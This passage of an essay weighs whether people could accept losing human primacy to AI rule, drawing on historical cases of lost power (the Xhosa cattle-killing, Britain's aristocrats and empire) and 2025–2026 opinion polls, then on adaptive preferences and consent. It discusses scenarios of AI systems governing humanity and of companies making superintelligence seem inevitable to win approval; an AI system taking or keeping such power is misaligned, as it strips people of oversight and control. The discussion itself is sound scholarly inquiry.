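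In 1856 a girl of about fifteen named Nongqawuse said she had met strangers near the mouth of the Gxarha river. She said they told her that the dead would rise and bring new cattle and grain, but only if the Xhosa killed their cattle, destroyed their grain and stopped planting. Sarhili, the most senior Xhosa king, supported the prophecy, and most families eventually obeyed. Each time a promised day passed without a resurrection, believers blamed those who had kept their cattle, and more people killed theirs. The last major promised day passed in February 1857.

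*The Dead Will Arise* (1989), J. B. Peires's standard history, estimates that the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle and that about 40,000 people starved to death. During 1857 the Xhosa population of British Kaffraria, the territory Britain had annexed, fell from about 105,000 to under 38,000, as people died or left to look for food. Grey made the disaster worse. He closed a charity that was feeding the starving, sent tens of thousands of people to work for colonists, imprisoned chiefs on Robben Island and gave much of their land to settlers.

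Historians still disagree about why the Xhosa killed their cattle. Colonial officials claimed that the chiefs had planned the famine to drive desperate men to war. That is implausible, since an army needs food. Many Xhosa have believed that Grey tricked Nongqawuse, perhaps by hiding men in the reeds to speak to her. Peires found no good evidence for this, though he thought Grey had exploited the famine ruthlessly. He argued instead that the prophecy made sense to people whose herds were already dying. Xhosa beliefs about pollution gave them a reason to get rid of tainted cattle, and missionaries had taught them that the dead would rise. Chief Phatho, who had lost nearly all his cattle to lungsickness, became one of the firmest believers.

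In *"They No Longer Care for Their Chiefs"* (1991), Timothy Stapleton argued instead that by destroying the cattle on which the chiefs' wealth depended, commoners were rebelling against chiefs who had failed them. Helen Bradford, in *Women, Gender and Colonialism* (1996), criticised historians for neglecting the prophecy's references to sexual misconduct and taking too little interest in Nongqawuse herself. These explanations are partly compatible, but all include causes other than lost influence, and the cattle-killing might not have happened without lungsickness.

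The prophecy began in Sarhili's country, beyond the colonial border, among people who still governed themselves. They had watched their neighbours lose their independence and had reason to expect to be next. The worst reaction thus came from people who were afraid of losing power and still had the means to do something drastic. This is more relevant to the generation that lives through a handover than to the teacher's generation. The generation living through it might also depend on the systems it wanted to be rid of, as the Xhosa depended on their cattle, and a leader who promised that life would be better without them could do enormous harm.

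### Britain's aristocrats

In the 1870s about 7,000 families owned roughly four-fifths of the land in the British Isles. They filled the House of Lords and most cabinets, and ran the counties as magistrates. *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), by David Cannadine, describes how they lost nearly all of this power in about two generations. Cheap American grain cut their rents, Parliament gave the vote to farm workers, elected councils took over the counties, and the government raised taxes on large inheritances. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block laws.

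A substantial minority resisted, and in the final vote in 1911, 114 peers opposed the bill and lost by only 17 votes. Some of them then encouraged Protestants in Ulster to prepare for armed resistance to Irish self-rule. Most of their class adapted by selling land, sitting on company boards, and marrying the daughters of American millionaires. Many also took posts that Cannadine regards as largely ornamental, such as lord mayor of an industrial city or governor of a colony, where they wore splendid uniforms and made few important decisions. Dean Ball's prediction that people's work would become ritual or play-acting fits these posts quite well.

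Later historians have found that the aristocracy's fall was less severe than it first appeared. F. M. L. Thompson suggested in 1963 that a quarter of England changed hands in the four years after the First World War, but John Beckett and Michael Turner re-examined the evidence in 2007 and concluded that this figure was far too high. Matthew Bond and Julien Morton (2022) used probate records to follow aristocratic families from 1858 to 2018, and found that their wealth declined for much of the twentieth century but recovered strongly towards its end. Under a scheme from the 1930s, a family could also give its house to the National Trust, a conservation charity, and go on living there.

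Nobody surveyed the aristocrats' happiness. Their memoirs contain plenty of bitterness, but the ones who wrote memoirs were likely the ones who missed their old lives. Their grandchildren became bankers, farmers and army officers, and there is little sign that they suffered from having no hereditary right to rule.

In some ways, the comparison makes losing primacy to AI systems look easier than it would be. The aristocrats lost power to people in their own country, whose ranks they could join. A duke's son could stand for election to the House of Commons, and many did. People who lost primacy to AI systems could not marry into the new ruling class or expect to win a seat in it. The aristocrats also kept the vote, the protection of the law, and enough political influence to make confiscation difficult. They fared much worse in Ireland, where they were at odds with most of the population and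 rebels burned down more than 200 of their houses between 1920 and 1923.

### A country after empire

Between 1945 and 1965, the number of people Britain ruled outside the United Kingdom fell from about 700 million to about 5 million, most of them in Hong Kong. In 1962 the former American secretary of state Dean Acheson said that Britain had lost an empire and not yet found a role. The remark offended British politicians, but life was getting better for most of their voters. Income per head grew more than twice as fast between 1950 and 1973 as it had between 1870 and 1913, when the empire was near its height.

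Historians disagree about how much ordinary British people cared about the empire. John MacKenzie's *Propaganda and Empire* (1984) showed that the empire was everywhere in advertising, schoolbooks and popular entertainment. Bernard Porter replied in *The Absent-Minded Imperialists* (2004) that people can be surrounded by propaganda and take little notice of it. In a government survey in the late 1940s, about half the respondents could not name a single colony. If Porter is right, most British people did not mind their country losing its lead because they had never felt they shared in it. Most people might not mind humanity losing its lead for the same reason.

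Other historians think the effects were real but slow. Stuart Ward argues in *Untied Kingdom* (2023) that the end of empire weakened the idea of being British, which helps to explain why Scottish nationalism grew. Some writers blame the 2016 vote to leave the European Union on nostalgia for the empire, though the historian Robert Saunders has argued that this explanation reveals more about the critics of Brexit than about the people who voted for it. In a YouGov poll published in 2020, 27 percent of British adults said they would like Britain still to have an empire, but most of those polled had grown up without one and did not want it back.

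Many people in Britain had also come to believe that their country had no right to rule others, so they could endorse the loss of its empire as freedom for the people it had ruled. Humans who lost the lead to AI systems might have no such consolation, unless they thought the systems had been unjustly held down. Britain also kept its own government and its nuclear weapons, and the United States, which replaced it as the leading power, was an English-speaking ally. Most of the violence took place abroad, including in Kenya, where British forces held tens of thousands of people in camps.

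### How much of the harm came from lost influence

The people who fared worst lost a way of life along with their power, while the British mainly lost rank. The teacher's loss is also one of rank, so if the British cases are the better guide to her, she has little to fear for her happiness. But the cases differ in too many ways to show that losing rank does no harm in itself. The British had enough to eat, no epidemic killed them in large numbers, and nobody took their children away. Hunger, disease and force would have harmed the Crow and the Xhosa even if their chiefs had kept their power.

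Jane Costello and colleagues could study one of these factors more or less separately. They were following the mental health of 1,420 children in rural North Carolina, about a quarter of them American Indian, when the Eastern Cherokee opened a casino in 1996 and began sharing the profits among all members of the tribe. *Relationships Between Poverty and Psychopathology* (2003) reports that some Indian families escaped poverty as a result. Before the casino, their children had behaved as badly as other poor children. Afterwards they behaved about as well as children who had never been poor, though their anxiety and depression did not change.

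This suggests that a good part of the harm people attribute to conquest or lost culture may come from poverty, which a kind AI government could prevent. But the money came from a business that the Cherokee owned and ran under their own laws, and families might have responded differently to the same payment from Washington.

### Whether self-government made the difference

Evidence from British Columbia could support the case for reserving some domains for humans, since communities there that ran more of their own affairs did better. Britain fits the same pattern, because it lost its empire but went on governing itself.

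The other cases don't fit well with the idea that self-government protects a people. Sarhili's Xhosa were independent when they began to kill their cattle, so self-government was not enough to protect them. The English aristocrats lost control of local government to elected councils in 1888, and most of them lived comfortably afterward, so they did not need to control a government of their own. They did need a government that would protect their property and leave them free to choose how to live. Elected councils did that well for rich families who belonged in the country. The First Nations could not count on the Canadian government to do the same, because it had spent a century trying to abolish their way of life.

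Self-government may therefore matter mainly as a defence against rulers who mean harm or do not understand the people they rule, in which case a benevolent AI system would make it unnecessary. Or it may matter because people do better when they run things themselves, in which case even excellent schools and clinics would benefit a community less if it had no part in running them. The evidence from British Columbia is consistent with both explanations, since no First Nation has lived under a distant government that was wise and kind.

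The bands also had to win their powers, many through years of negotiations and lawsuits. Since 1982 Canada's constitution has recognised Aboriginal rights, so a court can rule against the government and expect it to obey. A town that ran its swimming pool only with AI systems' permission would have no such court, unless the systems had bound themselves to one they could not overrule.

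## What the public says, and whether acceptance would be consent

Pollsters questioned people about AI many times in 2025 and 2026, but no published poll seems to have asked whether they would accept a world in which AI systems led humanity or succeeded it. The polls cover related subjects, such as jobs, safety and who should have the final say on a loan. Even if a poll asked directly, a yes would be hard to interpret, because people may say yes either because they want something or because they see no way to avoid it.

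### The closest questions

In June 2026, 52 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 percent in 2021, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among adults under 30, the concerned share rose from 31 to 55 percent. The survey of 3,488 people had a margin of error of 1.8 points. But Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel (*Attitudes about AI*, 2026). Someone who fears for her job and someone who fears for humanity's standing would give the same answer. Many were probably thinking about work, since 71 percent expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years.

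A poll of 1,004 likely American voters in February 2026 came closer. Given two statements, 80 percent preferred the one that began "AI should serve people, not replace them", and 10 percent preferred the one that said AI progress should move fast, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026). But the first statement also called for privacy rights, protection for children and accountable companies. A voter who would gladly live under a wise AI system but wanted to keep chatbots from manipulating her children would probably have picked it too.

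In the same poll, 72 percent agreed with the principle that AI must not drastically narrow the choices open to humanity or "irreversibly reduce our agency over our future", which is close to a statement in favour of human primacy. Seven percent disagreed and 21 percent were unsure. But people tend to agree with principles that sound reasonable, and this one did not mention anything they might have to give up, such as a cure for cancer.

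The Future of Life Institute's earlier survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), did mention benefits. In the autumn of 2025, 2,000 American adults read a description of superhuman AI that could, among other things, coordinate complex global systems better than human-led institutions. Sixty-seven percent thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, while 65 percent thought that the replacement of human decision-making was a good reason not to, and 66 percent thought the same of human extinction. The figures for all six risks fell between 61 and 66 percent. Those who disliked the technology probably called every risk a good reason to stop it, since people can hardly think that losing decisions to AI is about as bad as everyone dying.

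The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, called the results "a clear mandate for policymakers" in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, which also favours regulation, support for oversight of AI ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on how the question was worded. Most Americans probably want humans to stay in control, but the exact percentages don't mean much.

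### Whether people would refuse a better machine

Dean Ball and Dario Amodei think that humans should stay in charge even if machines have better judgment. Polls rarely test whether the public agrees, because most people doubt that machines will have better judgment. When YouGov (2026) questioned 1,099 American citizens in the spring, only 17 percent expected that in ten years AI would be better than professionals at writing legislation, and 13 percent expected it to be better at making complex ethical decisions. People who reject AI government because they expect it to be incompetent haven't said whether they would accept it if it governed well.

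Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll that asked 1,397 American adults to suppose an AI tool had been proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Only 3 percent would rely on the AI alone, while 81 percent wanted both and 14 percent wanted only the human. The 81 percent may have thought that two readers would catch more tumours than one, which has little to do with who should lead. The 14 percent preferred a person even on the assumption that the person would make more mistakes. That is close to Amodei's position on government, but few respondents took it. In the same poll, 80 percent would not take a job in which an AI program supervised them directly. Some may have objected in principle, and others may have expected the AI to be a bad boss.

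Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found a similar reluctance in an online survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority. Answers about AI may also depend on whom respondents associate with it. Between late 2024 and August 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 percent.

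Americans are also pessimistic about personal control. In July 2025, Elon University asked 1,005 adults how AI would change people by 2035. Forty-nine percent expected mostly negative change in individual agency, defined as "the ability to act independently in the world", and 11 percent expected mostly positive change, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025). For identity, meaning and purpose in life, the figures were 42 and 9 percent. According to the center's summary (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025), better-educated people were more pessimistic, although they are usually more optimistic about new technology. Alan Turing had suspected that thinking machines would bother intellectuals most.

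Many people have both hopes and fears about AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. Sixty-four percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not", and 66 percent agreed that it would let humanity push beyond its current limits. At least 30 percent must therefore have agreed with both.

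### Outside the United States

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. In South Korea, where Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo, only 16 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited.

In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries whether they would like to reduce the number of national legislators and give those seats to an algorithm. Fifty-one percent of Europeans and 75 percent of Chinese respondents were in favour, while 60 percent of Americans were against. Some of those in favour may only have been expressing a low opinion of politicians, and they answered before chatbots made AI familiar. Human legislators would have kept the remaining seats and could have voted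 to take the others back. Still, the answers suggest that many people don't think only humans may govern.

Germans seem less keen on AI taking control. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated what AI might do within ten years on a scale from −100 to +100. AI that makes political decisions averaged −50, AI that humans can no longer control −46, and AI that destroys humanity −43. Taken literally, this would mean that respondents considered AI making political decisions worse than human extinction. They thought these two outcomes about equally unlikely, so disbelief doesn't explain the order. People rating dozens of items quickly probably don't compare them with one another, which is one more reason not to treat such ratings as considered choices.

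Some polls collect only predictions. Respondents to the Swedish survey behind *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) said whether they expected AI development to lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control". Someone who answered yes might welcome such machines, dread them or have no opinion.

### How people judge extinction

Experiments on human extinction show more about how people weigh humanity's future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked British and American adults to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked these participants whether the first step, from no deaths to 80 percent, was worse than the second, from 80 percent to everyone. The first step adds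 four times as many deaths as the second, but only the second ends humanity's future.

Only 23 percent of the British participants and 19 percent of the Americans thought the second step was worse. The figures were 50 and 39 percent among other participants, who were reminded that survivors could have a long future. They were 77 and 67 percent among a third group, who first read that, if humanity survived, it would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no wars, crime or depression.

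People care about the distant future once someone mentions it, and they care more if it will be good. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a handover, who promise a very good future with people in it. But the description did not say who would run that future. If it had said that AI systems made all the important decisions, participants might have cared less about losing that future, or just as much. The results also suggest why people might hardly notice the loss of human primacy. Without a reminder of the distant future, participants seem to have thought mostly about the deaths, and a handover need not kill anyone.

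There is little sign of public support for successionism. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one Chinese and two American samples, 66 to 70 percent of participants said human extinction within the next century would be bad, and 7 to 9 percent said it would be good. The rest said neither. The question did not mention an AI successor, so those who called extinction good may have been thinking of wildlife. Most participants also imagined a catastrophe with great suffering. A successionist could fairly object that nobody has asked the public about a painless replacement by something better.

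### What silence would show

AI systems might take over more decisions each year without people ever voting on a handover or doing much to stop it. Polls give reason to doubt that the public would have accepted this, even if a government said it had.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The silence of voters who expected extinction surely didn't mean they approved of it. Some may not have fully believed their own forecast, and others may have thought no politician could do anything about it. People may also be quiet because they don't know what is being built. Public First, a research firm, found that 44 percent of Americans did not know that leading AI laboratories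 were trying to build superintelligence.

David Hume made a related point about governments in 1748. Some philosophers held that people consent to a state's rule by continuing to live there. Hume compared these residents to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man can leave only by jumping into the sea, so his staying on board doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority. Staying doesn't show the schoolteacher's consent either, since the schoolteacher was born into the arrangement and has no practical way to leave it.

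The employee of a large AI laboratory whom Teslo quotes is in a different position, because he is helping to build the technology. He told her that permanent rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that nobody could now prevent superintelligence and he saw no other option once it existed. He said AI rule was much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Teslo thought he sounded resigned. A man who hands his wallet to a robber prefers losing it to being shot, but he hasn't consented to the robbery. Likewise, the employee is at most putting up with AI rule, without endorsing it.

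Everything he says depends on his belief that nobody can stop superintelligence. He may be right, but, as Jan Kulveit would point out, the belief also relieves him of some responsibility for his work. If he came to think that governments could stop it, he would have to decide whether he wanted them to.

### Wanting only what is available

If the employee lived under AI rule for thirty years, he might come to prefer it. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster wrote about such changes in *Sour Grapes* (1983), whose title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes the fox from a Stoic, who deliberately trains himself to want less. The fox's preference is adaptive because it changes without his intending it.

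The economist Amartya Sen concluded that deprived people often adjust their expectations, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well off they are. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, that asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5 percent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of the widows, although widows in India generally got less food and medical care.

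The philosopher Martha Nussbaum therefore proposed judging people's lives, whether or not they complain, against a list of things everyone should be able to do. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks for decades for less pay than men and apparently did not see this as an injustice. Nussbaum's list includes effective participation in the political choices that govern one's life. By that standard, the teacher lacks something important even if she is content, because her vote affects little besides the swimming pool.

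Critics reply that anyone can use the idea to dismiss testimony they dislike. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes discusses disabled people who say that their lives go well, and whom others suspect of having merely adapted to misfortune. She argues that these skeptics assume disability is a misfortune, which is the point in dispute. The same objection applies to the teacher, whose contentment is a symptom of loss only if human leadership was worth having. Doctors could have examined Sen's widows to find out whether they were ill, but no examination could show that the teacher is missing something.

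Present opinions may also be adaptive. Everyone who tells a pollster that humans must stay in control has lived only under human governments, and people may persuade themselves that the only option they have is the best one.

### Defending what seems inevitable

In 1994, the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in their theory of system justification that people are motivated to see the arrangements they live under as fair, even when those arrangements harm them. In the theory's strongest form, people at the bottom sometimes defend the system most because they have the greatest need to make sense of their position. Jost and colleagues reported in 2003 that poor Americans were more willing than others to let the government restrict criticism of itself. But in 2013 Mark Brandt tested the idea on survey data from more than 150,000 people in many countries. He usually found either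 practically no effect or that people with lower status thought less of the system. So there is little reason to expect that those who lost most under AI rule would become its strongest supporters.

Better evidence suggests that people make peace with what they can't avoid. In a 2012 experiment, Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons had participants read about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Those who read that the change was certain liked it more than a comparison group did, while those who read that it might still fail liked it less. The experiment was small, and Kay's work on compensatory control has been hard to replicate, but Laurin found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. She reported in 2018 that people in San Francisco thought better of a ban on plastic water bottles just after it took effect than just before, although they'd had little time to learn how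 well it worked.

If the same is true of AI, people will resist superintelligence until they think they can't stop it, and then view it more favorably. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 67 percent already expected developers to build superhuman AI, though 30 percent thought nobody ever should. An AI company that convinced the public superintelligence was inevitable might therefore create some of the approval it later cited as permission.

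### Sincere changes of mind

But people also change their minds for good reasons, including experience. Most residents of Stockholm opposed a charge for driving into the city before it began as a trial in January 2006. The city switched the charge off at the end of July and held a referendum in September, and a narrow majority voted to bring it back. By then voters had lived both with and without the charge and could have rejected it for good, so it would be unfair to call their votes resignation.

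Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher who worked on the scheme, has said that many people whose opinion changed believed they had supported it all along. Like the fox, they had changed without noticing, but they were free to vote no. So an unconscious change of mind isn't necessarily suspicious. But voters in a group of surrounding municipalities mostly rejected the charge, and the government introduced it anyway.

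People who had lived for years under AI systems that ended wars and cured their parents' cancers might come to accept AI rule in the same way. They would know something about it that nobody answering a poll in 2026 could. If critics would dismiss their approval whatever they said, no evidence could count in favour of AI rule, and the critics should admit that their objection doesn't depend on what people want.

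### Testing whether acceptance is consent

Elster argues that if a person wants something and is free to refuse it, necessity can't have shaped her want. He therefore suggests a test in which people get a real option to refuse, to see whether they take it.

Giving people a real option to refuse is difficult. Young Amish people choose as adults whether to join the church, and more than four in five do. But those who leave have usually had only eight years of schooling and may see much less of their families, so the figure probably overstates how many would stay if leaving were easy. Likewise, a country that could reject AI government only by becoming poor and defenceless would have little choice.

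Pollsters could run an inexpensive test now of whether people who accept AI leadership are resigned to it. They could ask half of a sample to suppose that superintelligence is certain to arrive, and the other half to suppose that a treaty could reliably prevent it, and ask both whether they would accept AI leadership. If acceptance were much higher in the first half, much of it would be resignation. A simpler question for the laboratory employee is whether he would stop every laboratory in the world at once, including his own, if he could.

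A government could go further and copy Stockholm. It might let AI systems run one province for five years, return it to human officials for two, and then hold a secret ballot whose result everyone had agreed to respect. The officials would have to keep their skills, or voters would be comparing a good AI government with an incompetent human one. Voters would also need information that did not come from the AI systems they were judging.

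Even this would test only whether people wanted AI systems to govern a province while humans still led the world. The teacher could not try out human primacy for two years and compare. AI systems could offer her a district where people decided everything, but they would still have no effect on the direction of the century. To offer her human primacy, the systems would have to be willing to step down everywhere if people asked, and people would have to be able to take over.
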